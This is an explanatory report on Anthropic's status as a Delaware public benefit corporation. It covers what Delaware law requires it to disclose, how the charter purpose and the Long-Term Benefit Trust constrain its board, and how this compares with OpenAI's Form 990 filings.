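# Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation: what it must disclose and what it has disclosed

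## Anthropic's legal form, its stated purpose and the records it leaves

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 2026. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Every Delaware corporation files this founding document, also called the charter, with the state, and it is open to the public.

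An organization's legal form largely decides which records it has to publish. Charities file a public tax return every year. Private companies can keep nearly everything to themselves, while listed companies publish a great deal, most of it for investors. Anthropic, which has never been a charity, was a private company from 2021 until the autumn of 2026 and is now listed.

### What a public benefit corporation is

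*Public Benefit Corporations*, a short subchapter of Delaware's corporation law, requires a company that adopts the form to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter and to state in the charter's heading that it is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The statutory examples range from artistic and religious effects to scientific and technological ones. Delaware's ordinary corporation law otherwise applies, so a PBC has stockholders, can pay them dividends and can sell itself. It also pays tax on its profits like any other business.

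The 2022 sale of Twitter illustrates what the balancing duty is for. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, on the case. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to the stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a PBC have legal grounds to weigh the public interest against such an offer, though they remain free to accept it.

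A charter purpose also has legal standing, unlike a slogan such as Google's "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus but did not bind the company. How tightly Anthropic's purpose binds its directors is less clear. The statute requires them to balance competing interests but does not set how much weight each gets, and the experts Ortutay interviewed thought Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Sections 365 to 367 of the code, on directors' duties, reporting and lawsuits, govern how far anyone can check or enforce the company's pursuit of its purpose.

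According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and commercialization. They chose to make it a public benefit corporation because they wanted a structure that would commit it to safety and still allow investors a profit.

As a PBC, Anthropic is a taxable business with stockholders, not a nonprofit. A nonprofit may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it, and in return it can obtain exemption from income tax. Delaware law forbids a merger between a nonprofit nonstock corporation and a PBC. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and that its founders say they will give away 80% of what they own, but these promises do not change the company's legal form.

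"B Corp" is a separate certification that B Lab, a private nonprofit organisation, awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Delaware law does not require a PBC to have this or any other outside certification, though a company may require one in its own charter or bylaws. PBC status alone is therefore not evidence that an outside body has examined the company's conduct.

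### Three kinds of public record

Most US organisations with tax-exempt status must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year and make it public. According to *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns, an exempt organisation files the full form if it has at least $200,000 in revenue or at least $500,000 in assets. Smaller ones file a shorter return or an electronic postcard.

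A private PBC files its charter with the state. At least every two years, it must also give its stockholders a benefit statement describing how it has promoted its public benefit. Delaware law does not require it to share that statement with anyone else. A company that wants to sell shares to the public first files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then reports to the market on a fixed schedule.

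| | Tax-exempt nonprofit | Private PBC | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | Form 990, every year | Charter; benefit statement at least every two years | S-1, then yearly and quarterly reports |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone for the charter, stockholders for the benefit statement | Anyone |
| Stated purpose | A mission line, which can change every year | The public benefit clause in the charter | None, unless the company is also a PBC |
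| Finances | Revenue, spending and assets; the form does not require an audit | No public accounts | Audited accounts |
| Officers' pay | By name | Not public | By name, for the top executives |

Anthropic is now both a listed company and a public benefit corporation, so it must give its stockholders the benefit statement as well as file reports with the SEC.

### OpenAI files Form 990, but its business does not

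OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the usual comparison because its nonprofit files Form 990 and Anthropic files no equivalent. The form includes a statement of the organisation's mission, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's statements from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It deleted a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities in 2018 and added the word "safely" in 2022. In 2024 it cut almost the whole text, leaving a mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or financial return. Willison notes that the statement has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

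ProPublica's pay data for 2018 include $384,167 for Dario Amodei, then a research director at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive. As a private PBC, Anthropic had no duty to publish comparable figures for its own executives.

However, the returns cover the nonprofit, and most of OpenAI's work moved out of it years ago, so they are not the accounts of the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the year after. OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows revenue of $691,271, total assets of $14.7 million and a single employee. Related organisations provided nearly all the pay of its officers and directors.

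OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the structure OpenAI has had since 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace directors at any time, although the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation's right to dismiss them is not exclusive. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

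Both companies run their business through a PBC, but OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, above the business and Anthropic does not. The Foundation's first tax return since the restructuring shows some of what the nonprofit adds to the public record. The New York Times obtained the return and reported, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), that the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants to over 200 organisations during the year.

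These figures show what the parent owns and gives away, but they don't include the accounts of the business. While OpenAI Group is private, it has no more duty to publish those accounts than Anthropic had. It would have to publish them if it went public, and OpenAI has confidentially filed for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026).

### What a Form 990 would have shown about Anthropic

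If Anthropic had filed Form 990 every year since 2021, outsiders would have had annual totals for its revenue, spending and assets, judging by OpenAI's return for 2024. They would also have known the directors' names, how many of them were independent, what the officers and best-paid employees earned, and who received the larger grants (OpenAI's list has 22, from $50,000 to $1 million).

Two of the governance questions on the form would have been especially useful: whether the organisation has significantly changed its governing documents, and whether anyone outside the board can elect directors. An organisation that answers yes to either must explain why, so Anthropic would have had to explain a good deal about its governance.

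The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares, Class T stock, which carries no right to money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this stock generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. A separate document, the Trust Agreement, sets out the Trust's powers and how they can be changed.

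A Form 990 would not necessarily have made the Trust Agreement public, since a written description is enough to answer the question. The form also does not cover how a company tests its models, or what its directors decided when a safety concern threatened revenue. The organisation writes the section on accomplishments itself. OpenAI's entry for 2024 includes an early preview of its video model Sora and the free release of a model called o1-mini.

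The numbers have weaknesses too. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had obtained independent audited accounts for 2024. The information also arrives late, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed that return on 17 November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. If Anthropic had copied OpenAI's arrangement, with a nonprofit above the company that runs the business, the totals would have been the nonprofit's and might have been just as small.

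### The two wordings of Anthropic's purpose

The public benefit clause in Anthropic's charter is its closest equivalent to OpenAI's mission statement. A companion post by Willison (2026) gives both versions of the clause, from certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' governance, obtained from the state of Delaware.

In both versions of article III of its certificate, Anthropic promises to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". The 2021 certificate gives the aim as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 gives it as "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic kept that aim in its S-1. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman singles out the clause as an exception in a document that is mostly standard corporate text.

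The promised activity is therefore the same, but its stated purpose has changed. The 2021 wording names particular kinds of improvement, and a company could offer present-day evidence of each. The later wording drops these categories and adds a time horizon. This arguably gives directors firmer ground for holding back a profitable product that might cause harm years later. Delaware law counts reducing negative effects as a public benefit, and preventing a disaster is more naturally called a "benefit" than an "improvement".

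However, the newer aim is harder to check, because nobody can observe the long-term benefit of humanity over a two-year reporting period. Readers therefore depend on whatever shorter-term measures the board chooses.

Neither version mentions safety by name or ranks it above profit; the closest either comes is the word "responsibly". Anthropic uses stronger language in a passage of its regulatory filings that Ortutay quotes, where it says it strives to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. But the directors are legally required to weigh the benefit stated in the charter, so the charter's wording is the one to quote on what Anthropic has bound itself to do.

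Anthropic's charter clause changed once between 2021 and 2024, while OpenAI rewrote its mission line in three of those four years. This may partly reflect how much harder a charter is to change. Amending one ordinarily takes approval by the board and the stockholders, and then a new filing with the state. OpenAI's mission line is an entry on a tax form, which it can reword each year.

### From incorporation to the first day of trading

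Complaints about Anthropic's "limited disclosure" can refer to the period before or after October 2026, so their date matters. Before then, outsiders had the state filings and whatever Anthropic chose to publish. Since then, the company has been subject to securities law, which requires extensive disclosure to investors but was not designed to establish whether a company benefits humanity.

- 2021: Anthropic incorporates in Delaware. Its earliest certificate has the "improvement of humanity" wording.
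- By 2024: Anthropic's later certificates have the "long term benefit" wording.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic submits a draft S-1 to the SEC in confidence, a date given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The public cannot yet read the document.
- October 2026: Anthropic publishes its first Public Benefit Report, on its progress towards its charter purpose.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has filed an S-1, this time publicly.
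- 18 November 2026: Anthropic prices its shares at $83 each, above the expected range. The price values the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trading begins on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. The shares open at $111.50, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the sum raised at $81.3 billion, the largest ever in an initial public offering.

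## What Delaware law makes a PBC disclose, and who can enforce it

Under section 366(b) of the Delaware Code, the benefit statement that a PBC gives its stockholders at least every two years must include:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives
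- an assessment of that success

Suppose an AI company's board aims to keep its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its standard might be the share of dangerous requests the models refuse in testing. The facts would be the test results, and the assessment would be a judgment on whether those results are good enough. A stockholder would need both the standard and the results to check that judgment.

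The statement must also cover the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. The statute doesn't define this group, but for Anthropic it could plausibly include staff, users and people whose jobs its models change. A statement only about the long-term benefit of humanity would therefore be incomplete.

The board picks both the objectives and the standards, so it can choose objectives it has already met. Nobody outside the company has to check the facts. Cooley GO, a guidance site run by the law firm Cooley, notes that many companies use the statement to "tout" their public benefit purpose and choose to publish it on their websites.

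Anthropic has had a public benefit clause in its charter since 2021, so it should have given its stockholders at least two statements by the end of 2025. Outsiders had no legal means of confirming that it did. Now that the shares trade on Nasdaq, anyone can become a stockholder by buying one share.

### What the charter or bylaws can add

Under Section 366(c), a PBC's charter or bylaws may require it to issue statements more often, make them public, or use a third-party standard or certification. These duties apply only if the charter or bylaws include them.

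Any clause requiring Anthropic to report more often or more publicly than the statute does would be in Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 of the S-1, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, identifies as the company's charter and bylaw documents. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), company president Daniela Amodei promises to publish the report annually. That is more often than section 366(b) requires and for a wider audience, but the promise doesn't show that the charter or bylaws require it. Unless one of those exhibits does, Anthropic could stop publishing without breaking Delaware's PBC law, as long as its stockholders still received their statement.

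A binding clause in the charter is easier to remove than it used to be. *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which created the PBC in 2013, required approval from two-thirds of each class of stock to delete or change such a clause or the public benefit itself. The current code no longer contains that rule, so ordinary voting rules apply unless the charter sets a higher threshold. A clause in the bylaws is usually even easier to remove, because many charters let the board amend the bylaws on its own.

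### How the law judges directors

Section 365 sets a lenient test for whether directors have balanced stockholders' financial interests, the public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. A decision passes if it is informed, the directors have no personal conflict of interest, and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if a sensible person could have approved the decision, even if the court thinks the directors struck the wrong balance.

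If Anthropic's board released a model that its own safety staff wanted to hold back for another month, the directors would probably meet the test as long as they had read the staff's warnings, had no conflict of interest and could point to a reasonable ground for going ahead. They would probably also meet it if they delayed the model and lost a month's revenue.

Under Section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to people merely because they are intended beneficiaries. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but this does not give members of the public a legal claim on the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the PBC form permits directors to weigh public interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. The company gives this as a reason for creating the Trust.

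Delaware law also limits when directors must pay damages. A company's charter can exempt them from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests is not considered disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. In 2013 a company had to write that rule into its charter, but it now applies by default. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest over the balance, so founders who are directors, such as Dario and Daniela Amodei, do not lose the protection merely because they hold shares.

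According to a 2026 critique on LexBlog, these exemptions cover exactly the decisions that a company with a mission most needs to police. If a stockholder won, a court might still block or reverse a decision, but the directors probably wouldn't have to pay damages.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million. The 2013 act applied the threshold to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, and the current wording applies it to every type of suit to enforce the requirement.

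Anthropic's listing greatly lowered the threshold for suing. *The Filing*, from thesythesis.ai, gives the company's valuation as $965 billion when it submitted its confidential S-1 in June 2026, so a 2% stake would have been worth $19.3 billion. Few holders could have reached that threshold, even by pooling their shares. Rijo's account of the S-1 exhibits also shows that some of Anthropic's biggest backers sell it computing power, which would give them a commercial reason not to sue.

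After the listing, plaintiffs need $2 million of stock to sue. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which 241 people with 100 shares each would hold together. The SEC's *Form 4* (2026) for Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, records sales on 27 November at about $90 and $92 a share. At $90, the plaintiffs would need fewer shares, about 22,200.

In a derivative suit, section 327 of the corporation law also generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the decision being challenged. An activist who objects to a past decision therefore can't simply buy shares and sue over it.

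The lower threshold also helps stockholders who want Anthropic to give its mission less weight. The balance directors must strike includes stockholders' financial interests, so an investor could sue on the ground that the board gave up too much profit for safety. The lenient test protects directors against that suit just as it protects them against one claiming they neglected the mission.

Even stockholders who qualify to sue would find it very hard to win a suit alleging that directors failed to take enough care, according to Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor cited in Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech public benefit corporations*. The paper also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who calls a PBC's obligations "for all practical purposes, unenforceable" because members of the public cannot challenge the company in court.

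Little case law tests these views. *AI Governance*, an article by the investment firm Variant, finds no precedent on whether a PBC's mission binds it. Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI might have produced a ruling on a mission's legal force, but it failed in 2026 because Musk had sued too late. Ortutay adds that the few publicly traded PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic.

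### When the statement is missing or empty

Section 366 sets no penalty for a company that skips its benefit statement. The company does not file the statement with the state, so no official would notice that it was missing. A stockholder could ask a court to order the company to produce one. As worded, section 367's ownership threshold applies only to suits over the balancing required by section 365(a), so it would not block such a request.

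A statement with little substance is harder to challenge than a missing one. The statute requires "objective factual information", so a stockholder could object to a statement that only praises the company. But if the board has adopted a weak standard and reports honestly against it, the company has arguably complied. A false statement is riskier for a listed company, because investors may be able to sue under federal securities law if it misled them about something material.

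Stockholders can also ask for records under section 220 of the corporation law, however few shares they hold. They need a proper purpose, and if that purpose is to investigate suspected wrongdoing, they need some evidence to support the suspicion. Since amendments in 2025, the right has mainly covered formal records, including board minutes, papers given to the board and recent communications to stockholders. A recent benefit statement should count as one of those communications.

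Board minutes could show whether the directors discussed the public benefit before a major decision. However, Cooley GO advises companies to limit their liability by stating in board actions that the board has balanced the required interests. Such a statement in Anthropic's minutes would therefore be weak evidence of a real discussion. Papers that set out the options and their risks would be more useful.

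### States that require public reports

Delaware is unusual in letting companies share the statement only with stockholders. In *Rising to Their Full Potential*, Horton (2019) counts 33 states and the District of Columbia that allow benefit corporations, the general term for companies of this type. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) compares Delaware's rules with the model law that most of these states have largely followed.

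| | Model law | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | At least every two years |
| Readers | Shareholders and the public | Stockholders |
| Measure of success | A third-party standard | Standards the board chooses |
| Obstacles | The company must describe what hindered the benefit | No such duty |
| Directors' pay | In the report, though the company may omit it from the public version | No such duty |
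| Outside audit | No | No |
| Filing with the state | Yes, but most states left this out | No |

The *Annual benefit report* section of New York's Business Corporation Law also requires the company to explain how it chose its third-party standard. Arizona's *Preparation of annual benefit report* has similar wording.

A company can assess itself against a third-party standard without any outside check. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's introduction, describes third-party certification as mandatory in other jurisdictions, but the model law requires only this self-assessment. California's statute, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *About Those Ahem Benefit Corporations* (2014), expressly does not require anyone to audit or certify the assessment.

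The duty to describe obstacles might be the most revealing of these rules for a company like Anthropic. If competition had led it to shorten safety testing, for example, a report under the model law should explain how that hindered the public benefit. A Delaware board can leave the subject out unless its own objectives and standards cover it.

The model law is closer to Delaware's on enforcement. Under the model law, only shareholders have a statutory right to sue, and directors do not pay damages for failing to create a public benefit. The version Murray describes also has a 2% ownership threshold.

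### Few early benefit corporations published a report

Murray tested whether companies obey the stricter rules. In July 2014 he looked for reports from 123 benefit corporations formed in 2012 or earlier in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Twenty-three had closed, merged or become inactive, and only 8 of the remaining 100 had a report. He had expected 30% to 60% to have one.

Murray searched the websites of the 76 active companies that had one and tried to contact the other 24. Two replied, and both admitted they had not produced a report. Leaving out the 22 that did not reply would raise the compliance rate only to about 10%. He made all these contacts within a week so that companies would not hear about his study and rush to write reports.

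Murray suggests that the rules were costly to learn, the companies had limited resources and enforcement was weak. One company explained that it was still "in pilot mode without revenue" and apparently did not know that the law made no exception for this.

The study shows that a duty to publish achieves little if nobody enforces it, but it is a poor guide to how Anthropic behaves. The companies sampled were young, and many probably had no lawyer on staff. Murray believed that compliance was already rising, partly because he had discussed his findings. None of the four states was Delaware, where an outsider could not repeat his method because a company with no statement on its website may have sent one privately to its stockholders.

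### The arguments over Delaware's light rule

The main argument for Delaware's approach is that it lets a company choose measures that suit its own purpose, which matters when that purpose is as unusual as Anthropic's. A general standard for social and environmental performance might cover working conditions and energy use thoroughly, but readers might still learn little about whether advanced AI is becoming safer. Horton also discusses the objection that social disclosure is hard to formulate and interpret.

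Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors whose work Murray describes, argue that lawmakers exaggerate the benefits of mandatory disclosure in general and underestimate its costs. Companies spend money collecting data and drafting reports that readers often cannot understand or keep up with. A separate argument for limiting lawsuits is that directors who feared a suit over every difficult decision might avoid putting the public benefit ahead of profit.

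B Lab, the nonprofit behind the B Corp certification, has promoted benefit corporation laws, but its policy director told Murray in 2013 that Delaware's reporting rule was too weak because statements could come less often and companies had no duty to post or file them. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues more broadly that all three ultimately settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, despite their different legal structures. If she is right, a rule that lets the board choose its own measures and report only to investors leaves the people most exposed to financial pressure to resolve the conflict.

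Cost is a weak argument against a yearly public report from Anthropic. Lévesque cites the company's amended S-1 for revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a company that size can afford the report. Flexibility is a stronger argument, but it justifies only letting Anthropic choose its own measures, not withholding the results from the public.

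## Tracing Anthropic's governance before the share listing

Until Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, outsiders trying to learn who controlled the company relied mainly on its certificates of incorporation, its posts, and an article by the lawyers who helped design the Trust. The Trust Agreement, which sets out how stockholders can override the trustees, was not public.

### Buying the certificates from Delaware

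Anyone can order a copy of a company's certificate from Delaware's Division of Corporations for a fee. Zach Stein-Perlman got his copies in June 2024 and described them in AI Lab Watch. Another reader later paid $60 for the March 2025 version. Stein-Perlman put his copies in a shared online folder, so most people no longer need to buy the older versions. Willison learned of the folder in February 2026, when he asked Claude for an Anthropic equivalent of OpenAI's mission statements.

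The certificate is the most reliable of the three sources because it legally binds the company. It sets how many directors each class of stock elects, but it doesn't list the directors or the stockholders.

In the 2024 version, the board had five seats. Holders of voting common stock elected one director, and a group holding preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected another. The Trust could elect two directors from July 2024 and three, a majority, from November 2024. A comment on AI Lab Watch's post quotes the rule behind the November date. The last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic evidently passed $6 billion in about March 2024.

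The certificate also set the stockholder vote needed to change the Trust's rights under it. There were two ways to reach the threshold, and both became harder in November 2025:

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each voting separately | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
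| One combined vote | 75% of all voting power | 85% of all voting power |

Neither count included the Trust's own shares or non-voting preferred stock. A change also needed support from at least 75% of the directors, which means four on a five-member board, so two directors loyal to the Trust could have blocked it.

Stein-Perlman found another clause that seemed even more protective. As he read it, Class T stock lasts until the Trust agrees to convert it, and Anthropic can't take away the Trust's powers while the stock exists. He could not reconcile this with the voting thresholds and suspected he had misunderstood it. He admitted that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole and asked for a corporate law expert to read the document.

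### What Anthropic changed in September 2026

Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described the new version on 7 October. The Trust's 1,000 Class T shares had become a single share. This probably did not change the Trust's power, since the class elects the same number of directors however many shares it contains.

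A more important change was the removal of a clause in earlier versions that required either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of all directors to approve some board decisions. On a five-member board, 61% means four people, so the three directors the Trust could elect would have fallen one vote short. These decisions were listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not tell whether they included major ones such as dismissing the chief executive.

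The clause is no longer in the certificate, but loops thought the unpublished agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers. In the same post, loops predicted another amendment just before the listing to give the founders special voting rights.

### The design that Anthropic and its lawyers described

Anthropic had planned something like the Trust from the start. In its 2023 description of the Trust, the company traces the idea to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in its 2021 investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the legal structure. It then created Class T stock when its Series C funding round closed and promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

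The company's case for the Trust rests on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms with Anthropic, but a member of the public harmed by one of its models cannot. Anthropic argued that the larger these effects are, the less well ordinary corporate governance protects outsiders. It expected the Trust to stay out of everyday business. Its example of a suitable task was ensuring that managers have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

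The lawyers' account, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in October 2023, covers the mechanics in more detail. John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote it. They had advised Anthropic on the design as outside counsel, so they knew the documents well but were not independent.

According to the three lawyers, trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

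The Trust is a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim and has no particular beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees break the rules. The Trust Agreement instead gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers did not specify how much stock or how long.

They also described three ways to make major changes to the Trust:

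- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This option ends once the Trust can elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would then be seeking consent from directors they had chosen.
- A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers called the last option a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. The supermajority it requires grows over time, but neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave a figure in 2023.

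### What the announcements contained

After 2023, Anthropic's publications about the Trust were mostly notices about people. By July 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving.

Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left the trust in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left in April 2024. Anthropic eventually said that Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work and that Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. News of Matheny's exit was slow to spread. In the comments under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), someone inferred from a Time article that the other four trustees were still in place after Christiano left. The inference was later corrected because Matheny had left months earlier.

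In 2025 Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, as a trustee. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was joining the trust and that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both had served since the trust's founding. Terms last a year, so the other trustees had evidently renewed theirs before, but Anthropic did not explain why the renewals stopped or say whether either had wanted to stay.

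Most of the January notice is biography and praise. Daniela Amodei praised Cuéllar's ability to work across sectors, and the departing trustees complimented Anthropic's leaders. The most concrete achievement Shah credited to Bahl and Robinson was their part in appointing two directors. The notice also mentions that trustees advise the board, but it gives no example of their advice and does not report whether the board followed any.

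The July 2026 notice of the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, follows the same pattern. Anthropic added that trustees are paid only for their time and service, but did not give the amount. Bernanke joined Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, bringing the number of trustees to four, one fewer than in the 2023 design. Anthropic did not say in the notice how the trustees had voted or whom else they had considered.

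The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) covers Bernanke's appointment as a trustee and gives both sides of the argument over the Trust's worth. Sceptics doubt that such structures constrain a company much. Supporters reply that a trustee of Bernanke's standing makes the Trust's advice harder to ignore. His standing would matter most if the public knew when the company had ignored that advice, but Anthropic's notices don't report disagreements.

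Trustees received more information than the public did. Anthropic had committed to send them the results of certain safety evaluations and a quarterly report on how well it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling increasingly capable models. Stein-Perlman welcomed this but considered it much less important than power over board seats.

### The dispute over the unpublished Trust Agreement

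Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the public information was consistent with a Trust that stockholders could overrule whenever they disliked its decisions. A supermajority of stockholders could change or abolish the Trust, but outsiders did not know how large a supermajority was required or who held the voting shares. In AI Lab Watch, he suggested that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have enough votes. He added that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it might avoid upsetting them.

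He also argued that Anthropic could easily have published a few percentages, so its silence suggested that the terms were weak and would embarrass it. This is the least convincing part of his case, because companies often keep agreements with investors private out of habit, and the thresholds he found in the certificate soon afterwards were not obviously weak, at least from November 2025.

Some of Stein-Perlman's other worries also eased. Anthropic's Brian Israel told Time that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards a supermajority. But this gave the remaining holders a larger part of the vote, and outsiders still did not know who they were. Stein-Perlman had also feared that stockholders' right to "enforce" the Trust was a loophole. He later reported in the AI Lab Watch post that an independent person had told him this right was normal in Delaware and applied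 only if the Trust broke its own rules, though he had not verified this.

Anthropic defended the override by saying that the Trust is an experiment. It wrote that such an arrangement should be hard to undo but is rarely right on the first try, so it needed a way to correct it that did not depend on the trustees. The required supermajority would rise as the company gained experience and the stakes grew. This is a reasonable case for having an override, and Stein-Perlman accepted that some group perhaps ought to have power over the Trust. But he objected to the terms being secret, which Anthropic's defence doesn't explain. He suggested that Anthropic could at least let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion of it.

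Two years later, loops found no provision in the amended certificate that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Stockholders could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Since Anthropic had described an override, loops concluded that it must be in the Trust Agreement.

The finding narrows down where the override is, but it doesn't show that the Trust is more independent. The lawyers wrote in 2023 that the certificate and the Trust Agreement use the same amendment process. If so, the thresholds in the 2024 certificate were a fair guide to those in the agreement, but no outsider could confirm this.

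The certificate also refers to a Voting Agreement that Anthropic had not published. loops thought it might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which could make even its power to fill seats narrower than it looked. In the post, loops called on Anthropic to release both agreements at once, but conceded that waiting a month or two until the share sale would not matter much.

Publication would not have settled every doubt. In a comment on his 2024 essay, Stein-Perlman cited OpenAI as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match its documents. OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive within days.

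### The board in early October 2026

By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, four of which the Trust could fill. An outsider had to combine the certificate with Anthropic's announcements to work out who held which seat.

| Director | Who elects the seat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | Inference from the certificate |
| Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Inference from the certificate |
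| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | Inference from the certificate |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | Company announcement |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | Company announcement |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust | Process of elimination |
| Vacant | The Trust | Jay Kreps, a Trust appointee, left in May 2026 |

Liddell's entry is uncertain because Anthropic did not specify who elected him. When Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined in February 2026, Anthropic wrote only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. In 2025, it had said that the Trust appointed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. loops counted Liddell as a Trust appointee because the other seats appeared to be taken.

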